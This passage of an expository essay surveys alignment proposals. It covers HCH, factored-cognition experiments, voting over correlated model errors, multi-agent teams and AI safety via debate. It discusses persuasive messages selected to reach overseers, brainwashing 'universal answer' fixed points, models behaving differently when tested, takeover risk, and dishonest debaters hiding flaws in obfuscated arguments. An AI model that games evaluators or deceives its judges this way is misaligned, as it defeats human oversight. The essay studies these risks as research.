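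He also warned against combining the evidence for the two versions. HCH seems plausible because readers imagine thoughtful people with a day to spend on each question. Christiano's own confidence was mainly in the version whose workers see almost nothing, because he thought the other was too easy to attack. A reader who treats his confidence as further support for the version they imagined is therefore mixing support for two different proposals.

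The discussion under Saunders's post produced a possible compromise. Even if a high-bandwidth tree of 10²⁰ workers would almost certainly contain a successful attack, one of 10¹⁵ might not, and the smaller tree could be capable enough to design a good low-bandwidth system. But if an attack did reach the smaller tree, it could end up in the design and might affect the people checking that design.

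### Messages that spread up the tree

Harm can arise in HCH without anyone intending it. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued this in a 2022 essay, which he described as a deliberately uncharitable rant. He called HCH "The Infinite Bureaucracy" and said that most real bureaucrats are decent people trying to help, so a lack of good intentions couldn't be what is wrong with real bureaucracies.

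In the discussion that followed, he imagined a worker far down the tree who ignores the question and replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, and gives an argument for it. If the argument is compelling, the worker above passes the message on, whether or not it is true. A large tree will contain many such messages, and they compete wherever several reach the same worker. The messages that reach the top have been selected repeatedly for being hard to resist.

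The ten-level tree shows how strong this selection could be. Suppose one in a million of the ten billion workers at the bottom writes such a message, which makes 10,000 messages. Each has to get past ten people to reach the final answer. If each person has a 1% chance of passing on a stray message, the chance that any of the 10,000 gets through is about 10⁻¹⁶. If the message is compelling enough for each person to pass it on half the time, about ten will get through. This can happen even if the workers aren't foolish or dishonest, and the problem grows with the tree. Christiano had already listed a similar unsolved problem, that patterns which spread through a group because they are good at spreading might come to pursue their own aims.

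Wei Dai, who was sceptical of HCH, thought that Wentworth relied too much on experience with ordinary institutions. Economists attribute much of the waste in companies and markets to people wanting different things. Copies of one person share a goal, and the imaginary tree offers unlimited labour, so they could do as much checking and coordination as they liked. Shah added that one model would fill every position in the tree, so its developers could work out a careful way of cooperating once, whereas a human organisation has to train every employee.

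Wentworth accepted Shah's point but thought it should then be central to the proposals. He replied to Wei Dai that start-ups of about 20 people who broadly share a goal still have plenty of trouble coordinating. Much of the trouble comes from a lack of information, since it is hard to tell which piece of work caused a success or failure. Another participant described a shared house whose members trusted one another completely but spent hours each week negotiating Covid rules. They ended most of this by charging each person a dollar for every one-in-a-million chance of infection they brought home. Everyone could see from the price how much a risk mattered to the others, which they couldn't have worked out from goodwill alone.

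These examples show that people who share goals still need to find out what the others know. They don't show that this problem would make a tree with free labour fail, because no household or start-up has ever had free labour. Wentworth's argument about persuasive messages is harder to answer this way, because free labour adds people to write messages as well as people to check them.

An outside test would help, because a message can't influence the result of an experiment the way it can influence a reader. When another participant suggested giving the workers a laboratory, Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic. He also thought a society of his own copies might cope, mainly because they would watch for this problem and refuse to form a bureaucracy. But he distrusted that thought, because he expected that most people believe a society of themselves would run better than existing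 ones, and that most of them are wrong.

### More than one HCH

A message that persuades everybody who reads it raises a further problem, which concerns the definition of HCH. The original description, in which the machine answers as Hugh would if he had the same machine, requires that

*M*(*Q*) = H(*Q*, *M*) for every question *Q*.

A machine that satisfies this is called a fixed point, because Hugh, when given the machine, produces the same answers it does. There may be many fixed points. If Hugh just repeats the machine's answers, every possible machine is one. cousin_it suggested a more worrying case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If Hugh consults the machine about every question, a machine that always gives this answer is also a fixed point.

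Christiano agreed that if questions can lead back to one another without end, the choice of Hugh doesn't determine a single HCH. He said that if there is a bad solution, somebody has to rule it out, and he wouldn't count on a method magically finding the right one.

Defining HCH one level at a time removes the ambiguity for any finite tree, since each level depends only on the one below it. But the answers may keep changing as the tree gets deeper. If Hugh answers "yes" when he works alone but always contradicts his helper, each added level flips the answer. "What HCH would say" then has no meaning until someone chooses a number of levels.

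Bad fixed points could also affect training. In an exact tree, the universal answer appears only if some copy of Hugh thinks of it, but a trained model might produce it by mistake. The person who consults the model in the next round would read the answer and repeat it, and the model would then learn it as correct. The training process would detect no error, because the person and the model would agree.

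### Where Christiano stands now

In 2019 Christiano was still working on iterated amplification, according to AI Impacts' *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*. He wanted to build aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, and had told Yudkowsky that a method which made a system even ten times slower would be almost hopeless for this purpose. MIRI had the more limited aim of aligning one narrow system. By 2022, after the research group Ought had tried dividing problems among real people, Christiano had largely moved on to more basic research.

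He now leads ARC, where researchers study what a network computes instead of trying to approximate a tree of people. Their approach addresses a weakness in amplification, where developers can compare a model's answers with those of a person with helpers on only a sample of questions. ARC's rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour.

That rule has become more important as models have become better at recognising tests. Christiano said in a lecture that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for (reported in Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). A model that did this could imitate a trustworthy worker when checked but answer differently elsewhere in the tree.

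Christiano has also become much more worried about how little time is left. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes him as saying in November 2026 that the risk of an AI takeover within three years is high. In an interview that month, he said that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). According to Patel's summary, the hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving. People would then have to decide whether to trust a solution they might not have been able to find themselves.

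## What happened when people and models divided work into small steps

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether workers who each see only a small part of a problem can do difficult thinking together. People have divided simpler mental work this way for more than two centuries. Since 2018 researchers have tried it with harder problems, first with people and then with language models.

### Logarithms made like pins

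In the 1790s France's revolutionary government wanted new mathematical tables to go with its new system of measurement. Gaspard de Prony, who ran the project, had read Adam Smith's description of a pin factory, where each worker does one small part of making a pin, and decided to make logarithms the same way. In *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, he describes dividing his workers into three sections. Four or five mathematicians handled the theory and calculated some fundamental numbers, and seven or eight trained calculators prepared the instructions. According to History of Information's *de Prony Produces Mathematical Tables Calculated by Hairdressers*, about ninety people with no mathematical training then did the arithmetic. Many were hairdressers who had lost their work in the Revolution.

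These workers only had to add and subtract. The square numbers 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 show how that can be enough. The gaps between them are 1, 3, 5 and 7, and each gap is 2 more than the last. Anyone who knows this can continue the table by adding 2 to 7 to get 9, then adding 9 to 16 to get 25, without knowing what a square is. For logarithms, a rule of this kind is close enough only over a short stretch, but the planners can supply new starting numbers for the next one. A mistake early in a stretch spoils every later entry in it, so the planners will notice if they have calculated the last entry in advance.

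The hairdressers worked at home and made remarkably few errors, according to Knowledge (XXG), a copy of Wikipedia. By 1801 the project had filled 19 manuscript volumes, with values given to between 14 and 29 decimal places. The hairdressers could do the arithmetic without understanding logarithms because a few people who did understand them had already divided up the problem. The workers in HCH have to divide up the problem themselves.

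### Richardson's forecast

During the First World War, the English mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson tried to calculate the weather by hand. He divided a map of central Europe into a grid, took published measurements from a past day, and used the laws of physics to work out what should have happened over six hours. The Met Office's *Celebrating 100 years of scientific forecasting* says the calculation took him more than six weeks for a single location.

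Richardson calculated that the air pressure at a point in Bavaria would rise by 145 millibars, about a seventh of normal atmospheric pressure, when the actual pressure had hardly changed. American Scientist points out that he took only one time step, so the mistake can't have come from the cause people often blame, which is that errors can grow from one step to the next if the steps are too long.

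The problem was in the starting data. Pressure and wind in the atmosphere are normally close to balance, but in Richardson's figures they were not, and his equations turned the imbalance into large, fast waves. He then extended the rate of change at one instant over six hours. This is like measuring how fast the sea rises as a wave passes and concluding that the tide will rise at that rate all afternoon. Lynch (1999), in *Richardson's Marvellous Forecast*, adjusted the data to restore the balance and got a realistic change of 3 millibars. A second team could have checked all of Richardson's multiplications and approved every one without noticing that the forecast was badly wrong.

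In his 1922 book on the method, Richardson imagined a hall in which 64,000 human computers calculate the weather for the whole globe. Each group handles one region, and a man in the middle shines coloured lights on regions that get ahead or fall behind. The short film *Lewis Fry Richardson and his Forecast Factory* compares this hall to a modern supercomputer. Weather suits this arrangement because, over a short time, the air in one square of the map depends only on the air nearby, so each worker needs numbers only from the neighbours.

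Nobody built the hall, but Richardson's plan was sound. ThatsMaths' *A Prescient Vision of Modern Weather Forecasting* (2022) calls his methods the basis of modern forecasting, whose useful range has grown by about a day every decade. Electronic computers supplied the speed he had imagined getting from a crowd. But with his original data, even the 64,000 people would have produced the same wrong forecast.

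### Programming in relay

Arithmetic and weather calculations follow rules that specify each step. Ought, a nonprofit research organisation, wanted to know whether people could also divide up problems that lack such rules, which is the idea behind *factored cognition*.

In autumn 2018, Ought ran a relay for programmers using problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical puzzles that people solve by writing short programs. Each player worked on a problem for ten minutes, then passed the notes and code to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. By the end of the year, 98 people had taken 281 turns on 40 problems, about 47 hours of work in total, and had solved four of them.

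One capable person would have needed between 20 and 90 minutes for each problem, and so could have solved at least 31 in 47 hours. The comparison is a little unfair to the relay, because some players couldn't have solved these problems alone either, and most had little practice at working this way.

Much of the trouble came from handing work from one player to the next. Some players opened a ten-page document and spent their whole turn reading it. One problem passed through 41 people, none of whom had time to find a mistake in a single line of code. Players made the most progress when someone had left them a small job that made sense by itself, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

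Rohin Shah had predicted this before anyone played, guessing that the relay would be more than 50 times slower than he would be on one of the harder problems because people need so long to explain things to each other. He would have been more hopeful about 30-minute turns. If a player needs eight minutes to catch up, a ten-minute turn leaves a fifth of the time for new work, while an eight-hour day leaves 98% of it. The relay is therefore stronger evidence against versions of HCH with very short turns than against versions with day-long turns, although a harder problem would also take longer to catch up on.

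Ought also tried dividing questions into trees, as HCH does. In seven one-hour sessions, groups of seven to ten people worked mostly on reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance exam. Each person usually had 90 seconds for one piece of a question. Questions that take one person five to ten minutes took the group at least one or two hours. Ought still thought people could learn to answer them reliably with more practice and time, and described factored cognition as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

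### Judging arguments one step at a time

In 2019 Ought switched from dividing up the work of answering a question to dividing up the work of checking an answer, which is often easier. In the new experiments, a judge had to decide what a music critic thought of an album but could read only 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One was honest, and the other tried to get the judge to accept a wrong answer. Whenever the judge asked them a question, they again gave competing answers, and a new judge chose between them. Ought reported that October that one such tree of questions was still unfinished after two months, when 22 people had completed 195 assignments on 42 subquestions.

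Ought then tried short arguments with a fixed structure. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), experts read Roger Ebert's film reviews and made a claim about each that was clearly true or clearly false. They supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with short quotations. Another expert added quotations that counted against them. Each judge saw a single step and estimated the probability that its conclusion was true. An argument passed only if the judges' combined estimate for every step was high enough. The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments.

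People who saw only the claims did no better than chance. When judges saw the fullest version of the arguments, which had about four steps on average, the method sorted 69% of the claims correctly. It accepted 11 claims, 10 of them true, but rejected 14 of the 24 true claims. The 69% figure is favorable to the method because the researchers chose how to combine the estimates after seeing the data. Two other ways of combining them gave accuracies of 59% and 55%. The fuller arguments did not clearly do better than one-step arguments.

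The main difficulty was that judges disagreed widely about the same step, even though no argument was long. Some judges also lacked the information they needed. For example, judges assessing the false claim that a film featured a group of high-school activists saw quotations in which the critic called the characters "rich kids" and "brats". The whole review made it clear that he meant immature adults, since it mentioned that one of them had finished college, but nobody could show this in a quotation short enough for the experiment. Wei Dai's translator has the same trouble, because her skill works only on whole sentences.

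Ought's staff chose claims that suited short arguments, so the results may not apply to other kinds of claims. Ought hoped to move on to arguments five levels deep, but according to its list of later work, it turned to forecasting and then to Elicit, a research assistant built on language models. Ought has since made Elicit a separate company.

### Whether most problems can be divided

John Wentworth thinks that anyone who has worked at a company of more than a dozen people should have expected Ought's relay to fail. One of his examples is a business owner who hires a lawyer to write a contract. A single person who knew both the law and what the business needs would usually write a better contract than the two of them together. People have had this problem for centuries, and anyone who solved it could have made a lot of money. An engineer who agreed with him recalled that the best solution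 to a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the software, which a team that knew only about lasers would never have thought of.

Wentworth accepts that some problems divide well. A factory can buy screws without knowing how they were made, and a production line divides the work of building a car. He is also more hopeful about dividing problems in mathematics than problems that involve the physical world. But he argues that aligning AI by factored cognition requires nearly all problems to divide, including their subproblems at every level. If a problem has 100 essential parts and each has a 99% chance of being divisible, the chance that all of them are is only 37%.

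In the successful cases, someone who understood the whole job usually worked out how to divide it, and often other people then spent years improving the division. Ought's volunteers had to invent a division within the time limit, with a few hours of practice at most. Their failures suggest that finding a good division can be harder than doing the pieces, but they are only weak evidence that nobody could divide such problems.

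### How small errors add up

A good division of work may still fail because workers make mistakes. If each step independently goes wrong with probability *e*, and one wrong step ruins the result, the chance that all *n* steps go right is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. With an error rate of 0.1%, this is 37% for 1,000 steps and less than 1 in 10⁴³⁴ for a million steps.

Giving each step to several workers and taking a majority vote makes errors much rarer. A majority of three is wrong only if at least two workers are, which has probability 3*e*² − 2*e*³, or about three in a million. With five workers, at least three must be wrong, which has probability about 10*e*³, or one in a hundred million.

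| Workers for each step | Chance of getting 1,000 steps right | Chance of getting a million steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Practically zero |
| 3 | 99.7% | 5% |
| 5 | 99.999% | 99% |

Five times the labour therefore turns a hopeless task into a nearly certain success. But the calculation assumes that one worker's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. That is roughly true of slips like misreading a digit, but not when all the workers believe the same wrong thing.

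Suppose one step in 10,000 depends on something the person we copied never understood, so every copy gets it wrong. A million steps will include about 100 of these, and the chance that they include none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. Adding more copies to the vote doesn't change that chance. Exact copies of a person who receive the same question in the same state should give the same answer, so a vote among them wouldn't correct any errors.

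### Models that make the same mistakes

Copies of a language model are a little better off, because the computer usually picks each token partly at random, so their answers vary. Someone can ask a model the same question many times and take the most common answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) cites an experiment in which this raised a model's score on school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points. Voting can remove mistakes that vary between attempts, but not those the model makes nearly every time.

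*Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which is about competition mathematics, gives a formula for how much the votes are worth. If *N* attempts have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they count as

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

independent votes. With ρ = 0.3, eight attempts are worth only 2.6 votes. However many attempts we add, the total can never exceed 1/ρ, which here is about 3.3. The obvious remedy is to tell each copy to use a different strategy, such as working backwards from the answer, but when tried, it didn't work.

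Another remedy is to use different models, but they also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on about 14,000 questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, while picking among the wrong answers at random would give 33%. The more accurate the models were, the more their mistakes coincided, even if different companies had made them.

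A vote among different models can therefore do worse than one good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the 15 gave the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but voting couldn't identify which one. According to the statistical model in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), even a very large committee will keep making some errors if its members tend to err on the same cases.

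### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes MAKER, a system that combined tiny steps with voting to complete a task of over a million steps without an error. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *D* disks this takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves, so the 20 disks in the experiment needed 1,048,575. More advanced models that tried to write out a whole solution in one go had usually failed with more than five or six disks.

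MAKER treats each move as a separate job. The model receives the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. It knows nothing else about what came before. For every move, the system collects answers until one of them is *k* votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability *p* and all its errors are the same wrong answer, the right answer wins with probability

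*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

With *p* = 0.999 and a lead of three, a step fails about once in a billion times, which gives a 99.9% chance of finishing the whole puzzle. This is more reliable than a majority of five and takes fewer votes, since most steps need only three. Each extra vote of lead makes errors about a thousand times rarer, so a lead of four is enough for a task a thousand times longer.

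The researchers also had to deal with shared mistakes. They found that unusually long or wrongly formatted answers often came from confused reasoning, so they discarded these answers instead of repairing them. This reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong, though one step still took 18 rounds of voting.

MAKER used GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, so the method can make up for much unreliability. But the model, like de Prony's hairdressers, followed a strategy that someone else had devised. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish carrying out a plan from having the insight to make one, and they tested only the first. They have begun letting models divide up problems themselves, and early results on multiplying large numbers are promising.

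They also argue that tiny steps could make AI safer, since a model that sees only one step has little opportunity to plot with other copies of itself. That is plausible, but such a model also can't notice if the whole process is doing harm, any more than the man in the Chinese Room can.

### A shorter puzzle that voting couldn't solve

MAKER's success depended heavily on the task, as results on a different puzzle show. In Checkers Jumping, the player swaps two blocks of *n* pieces on a single row by sliding and jumping them, which takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) again gave the models the strategy and asked for one move at a time. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the method failed on puzzles larger than *n* = 11, which takes only 143 moves, and voting could not fix the problem.

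The model was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few hard ones. Voting makes errors on these hard moves more likely. If the model is right 40% of the time and usually makes the same mistake otherwise, MAKER's formula with a required lead of three votes gives the right answer only a 23% chance of winning. Pushkin and Abbé did not discard suspicious answers as MAKER does, but they doubt that doing so would catch mistakes the model makes confidently.

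They got further by giving the model more of the problem at a time. When the votes on a move disagreed, the system asked the model to work out eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and from the one before it, and compared the results. A bad move often led to a contradiction later, which gave the model a chance to correct it. With this change, o4-mini solved puzzles up to *n* = 13. Breaking the work into the smallest possible steps had removed the information the model needed to detect its own errors.

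The moves that were hard also differed from model to model, so a mixed group of models might do better here. This is more encouraging than the results on exam questions, where models often give the same wrong answer.

### When teams of agents help

The two puzzles have one correct move at each step. Companies also use teams of *agents* for less clear-cut work. Agents are language models that use tools such as web search over many steps. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, team and task. Each team had the same total computing budget as a single agent.

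On average the teams did 0.3% worse than one agent, but the results varied widely. In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator succeeded 63% of the time, compared with 35% for a single agent. One member could study the news while another read company filings and a third looked at the effects on the business. The coordinator then combined their findings.

In a planning game where players craft objects, a single agent succeeded 57% of the time, while the teams succeeded between 17% and 35% of the time. To make a wall, for example, one agent looked up the recipe, put the materials in place and crafted it. A team assigned one member to research the recipe and another to check which materials the team had, although everyone could already see them. Only the third member did anything necessary. Each move in this game depends on the ones before it, so the teams could do little in parallel, and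 their messages used up a budget that the agents needed for thinking.

Using a team also tended to stop improving results once a single agent could succeed more than about 45% of the time, because there was less left to gain and coordination took as much effort as before. The models date from 2025, and today's better ones exceed 45% on more tasks. But the experiment also fixed the budget, whereas HCH assumes as much labour as anyone wants, so it can't show what a team would achieve with ten times the budget of a single agent.

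Errors depended heavily on how the agents checked one another's work. In teams whose members worked separately and pooled their results, errors multiplied by an estimated factor of 17.2 compared with a single agent. When a coordinator checked the results first, the factor fell to 4.4.

Work divided into small steps is easier to check when wrong answers can be recognised. *On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) gives a mathematical theory of why dividing a task and cross-checking the pieces can make a network reliable, and finds the same principle in MAKER. The theory does not cover open-ended debate between models, because a message in a debate can be persuasive and confident but wrong.

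## Debate: whether a slow judge can settle an argument too long to read

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a zero-sum debate between two AI models, so that each gains by exposing the other's falsehoods. Both models see a question and choose their own answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information.

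In one example, a judge asks two debaters where to go on holiday. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Good debaters use their turns on whatever is most likely to change the verdict, so the judge hears nothing about beaches or the weather. Debate works only if lying is harder than refuting a lie.

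### From a million steps to one

Debate can save a judge an enormous amount of work, as an example about prime numbers shows. There are 82,025 primes below 1,048,576, but Alice claims there are 82,026. A clerk who tested every number, at ten seconds each, would need four months to find out that she is wrong. The judge in a debate can do it this way:

1. Alice says how many primes there are in each half of the range. Her two figures have to add up to 82,026, so at least one of them is wrong.
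2. Bob points to a half for which her figure is wrong.
3. Alice splits that half in the same way, and they continue.

Each round halves the range in dispute, and 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, so after 20 rounds only one number is left. The judge tests whether it is prime and sees that Alice's count for it is wrong. Doubling the original range would add only one round.

The same method works for a long calculation in which each step depends on the one before. Alice states what would be written on the clerk's paper halfway through. If Bob agrees with her, the mistake must come later, and if he disagrees, it must come earlier.

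The judge can read even less than this. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) considers a calculation in which every result is 0 or 1 and each step combines two earlier results. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. For a calculation of *s* steps, the judge needs to read only log₂ *s* + 3 bits. For a million steps, that is about 23 bits: 20 to identify the step, one for Alice's result there, and two for the results she combined.

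In all these cases, the judge learns something about a million steps by looking at one. This works only because she trusts Bob to point out a mistake if there is one.

### What the theorem assumes

PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory polynomial in the size of the problem, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues proved that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who works in polynomial time can decide any problem in PSPACE.

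Halving helps explain why this is true. A memory of *n* bits has only 2ⁿ possible states, so a calculation that fits in it must either finish within 2ⁿ steps or repeat itself forever. Repeatedly halving 2ⁿ steps leaves a single step after *n* rounds. A calculation with 100 bits of memory could run for 10³⁰ steps, and the debaters could still narrow their dispute to one step for the judge to check in 100 rounds.

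The original proof compares debate to a game. If Alice makes one statement *x*, Bob makes one reply *y*, and the judge applies a test *H* to the question *q* and both statements, then Alice can win if

∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

which means that she has some statement that passes the test whatever Bob replies. Longer debates add more turns to this formula, and with a polynomial number of turns it covers all of PSPACE. Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a novice at Go who can't tell a good move from a bad one but can count the score when two experts have finished playing.

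The theorem assumes several things that are not true of real debates:

- The judge is a short program that never makes a mistake. We may choose the program to suit the problem, whereas a human judge comes with beliefs of her own. If she wrongly accepts even one kind of step, a liar can build an argument whose only fault is a step of that kind.
- The debaters have unlimited computing power. In the debate about primes, Bob has to know the correct count for every range that Alice mentions.
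- Whoever is right can always find the flaw. This follows from unlimited computing power, but real debaters may know that an argument is wrong without knowing where.
- The calculation involves no chance. If it simulates 100 coin tosses, Alice can report heads every time. No single toss looks suspicious, though a fair coin would do this about once in 10³⁰ attempts.

Irving and colleagues called the theorem an analogy and said only experiments could show whether debate works with people. They imagined a proof thousands of pages long, in which the judge must check one inference that uses terms she has never seen. They expected this to make readers uneasy and listed the questions it raises, such as whether a debater could slip in a statement that only looks logical.

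### Obfuscated arguments

By 2020 researchers had tried debate with human debaters and judges. Barnes and Christiano report in *Debate update* that they fixed several problems but found one they couldn't fix, which they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can often make an argument with a fatal error that neither side can find.

Their simplest illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A computer can show in moments that this number isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. If a number isn't prime, it has a factor no larger than its square root. A liar who wants to convince the judge that RSA-2048 is prime can therefore pick some number *X* below the square root and argue:

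1. No number from 2 up to *X* divides RSA-2048.
2. No number from *X* up to the square root divides it.
3. So it is prime.

The honest debater knows that the first or the second claim is false, but he can't tell which, because anyone who could reliably tell would be able to find the factors. He has to guess, and guess again each time the liar splits the range he has chosen. There are about 10³⁰⁸ candidates for the smaller factor, so it takes about a thousand rounds to reach a single number, which almost certainly isn't the factor. The judge does the division, sees that the liar was right about that number, and gives the liar the win.

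The same trick fails with a small number. If the liar claims that 8,633 is prime, the honest debater can try every number up to 92 and find that 89 divides it. He can then point each time to the half that contains the error. The liar's argument has the same form in both cases, but only the one about the small number is short enough for the honest debater to search.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust an argument only if debaters checking it at random would find a flaw if there were one. A debater who can check a billion steps will find a single false step among a million. If there are a trillion steps, the chance of finding it is only 0.1%. But some long arguments fail only if many of their steps are false. If a trillion-step argument could reach a wrong conclusion only with 10,000 false steps, a billion random checks would find at least one of them 99.995% of the time.

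A judge can't reject every argument that is too long to search, because honest arguments can be that long too. A dishonest opponent can claim that a sound argument contains a mistake he can't locate. Every step the judge inspects will be correct, but this doesn't show that the argument is sound, because almost every step of an obfuscated argument is also correct.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect the RSA-2048 example to fool a careful judge. She could learn that factors are very hard to find, so failing to find one proves little, whereas mathematicians would probably have noticed an error in the proof that the quick test works. Barnes and Christiano were more worried by their debates about physics problems, such as one about icebergs. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could obfuscate every question they had been studying. The debater keeps adding claims that sound relevant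 and are probably true if the debater's answer is right, but only about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong. After enough of these, a debater with a wrong answer has several false claims to build on but doesn't know which ones they are, so questioning won't reveal them.

Much like Wei Dai's translator, an honest debater may also know the answer from experience but have no short argument for it that a layperson could follow. The honest arguments in these debates grew to about 30 claims before they were half finished. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single claim to favour the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this requirement was probably unreasonable. Ought's judges had disagreed widely about single steps of much shorter arguments.

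### Writing out the whole argument

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid obfuscation by requiring Alice to write out every step in a form that people could check. Bob either accepts the argument or names one step that he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Alice can no longer hide a flaw in an unwritten part of the argument, and Bob can find any flaw by checking the steps in turn. For a calculation of *T* steps, the honest debater needs only about *T* log *T* steps, even against a liar with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

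The protocol can also handle questions that people disagree about. Suppose a researcher asks whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice reviews the published studies. She leaves one out because of a flaw in its method, and predicts that three-quarters of human raters would agree about the flaw. If Bob challenges her, the judge asks some raters about that one study, and Alice loses if her prediction was too inaccurate.

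Alice can also no longer choose convenient coin tosses. Each debater supplies a number between 0 and 1, and the protocol adds the two, subtracting 1 if the sum is larger than 1. The result is random as long as at least one of them picks at random.

A fixed number of judgements can still be a very large number. When people's answers vary, the number of opinions the judge needs is about

192 × (150*K*)² × ln 100,

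where *K* measures how strongly small changes in people's opinions can affect the final answer. With *K* = 1, this comes to about 20 million. The theorem is meant to show only that the number doesn't depend on the length of the argument, so a practical version might need far fewer. But *K* can itself be as large as the number of steps, and then the protocol saves no work at all.

The method also fails if Alice can't write out the argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an AI's own reasoning may be short even when the version people could judge is far too long for the AI to produce. Barnes and Christiano had hoped debate would help most in these cases.

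### Letting the opponent give odds

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to splitting an argument into parts without writing it all out, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. The protocol works like this:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into a few smaller ones.
2. Bob, the estimator, gives the probability that each of them is true.
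3. Alice picks one and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. She splits that claim in turn, and they continue until they reach one that a person can judge.

After her opening answer, Alice gains points only by being right about the direction of Bob's errors, and she gains more when the errors are larger. Suppose she splits a false claim into ten parts, nine of them true, and neither debater knows which part is false. Bob gives each part a 90% chance of being true. Whichever part Alice picks is probably true, so Bob's estimate is probably off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw again in the next round, his error falls to about one point. So she gains very little from a flaw that she can't find herself. For any strategy she might use, there is a Bob who can limit her gains in this way with only moderately more computing power than she has.

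Alice can also lose with a sound argument because Bob is cautious. To win with a true claim, she needs a *stable* argument, in which small doubts about the parts can't add up to a large doubt about the whole. If each part has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of being wrong, where ρ is fairly small. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug found that it works, the claim that most studies support it has ρ = 4. A conclusion that needs 1,000 claims to all be true has ρ = 1,000, because each claim could have only a 0.1% chance of being false even though one of them certainly is. Unstable arguments lose under the protocol whether or not they are correct, so it is least suited to long chains of reasoning such as mathematical proofs, though computers can check many of those by other means.

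The theorem's guarantee also weakens as arguments get deeper. It guarantees the honest prover an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1) for an argument with *d* levels. With ρ = 4 and ten levels, this minimum is about one four-millionth of a point, which could be hard to detect amid the random variation in training. An early version of the proof defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong, but three of the authors later found and corrected the mistake.

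Other researchers disagreed about how much the result matters. One critic admired the proof but thought it shouldn't much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. Another replied that it should change the views of the many people who hadn't realised that obfuscation can make a debate less useful without making it less safe. He also asked whether it is enough for a suitable Bob to *exist*, since training might not find him.

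### Debates with human judges

In the first experiment on debate, Irving and colleagues used a weak image classifier as the judge and gave it only six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were chosen at random, it classified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two debaters who could see the whole image argued for different digits and took turns revealing pixels. The honest debater beat every possible lie on 88.9% of the images. That figure fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to commit to one digit in advance.

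These debaters could see more than the judge but didn't need to think better than the judge. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that the same was true in much of the later research. In 2022 Parrish and colleagues found that short debates didn't help people answer questions about a text they couldn't read in full. Michael and colleagues had more success in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), where debaters could quote from a text hidden from the judge. In 2024 Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger language models helped weaker judges who also couldn't see the text. But when Zachary Kenton's group gave judges all the information, also in 2024, debate did not consistently do better than letting them answer directly.

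Carro and colleagues hid nothing from their judges. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over pairs of statements about technologies unfamiliar to most people, such as "mirror life". Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words. The judges chose which statement they believed, once before the debate and once after, and about half of them started with a mistaken belief about the general topic. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. A single adviser who argued for one of the two statements, right or wrong, produced no improvement.

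Guessing between two statements would be right half the time, so the judges went from somewhat worse than guessing to somewhat better, and they were still wrong in more than 40% of cases. They did best when several of them took a weighted vote, which raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Irving and colleagues had worried that debate might not correct mistaken beliefs, and this is good evidence that it can. But 65% accuracy would be too low for important decisions.

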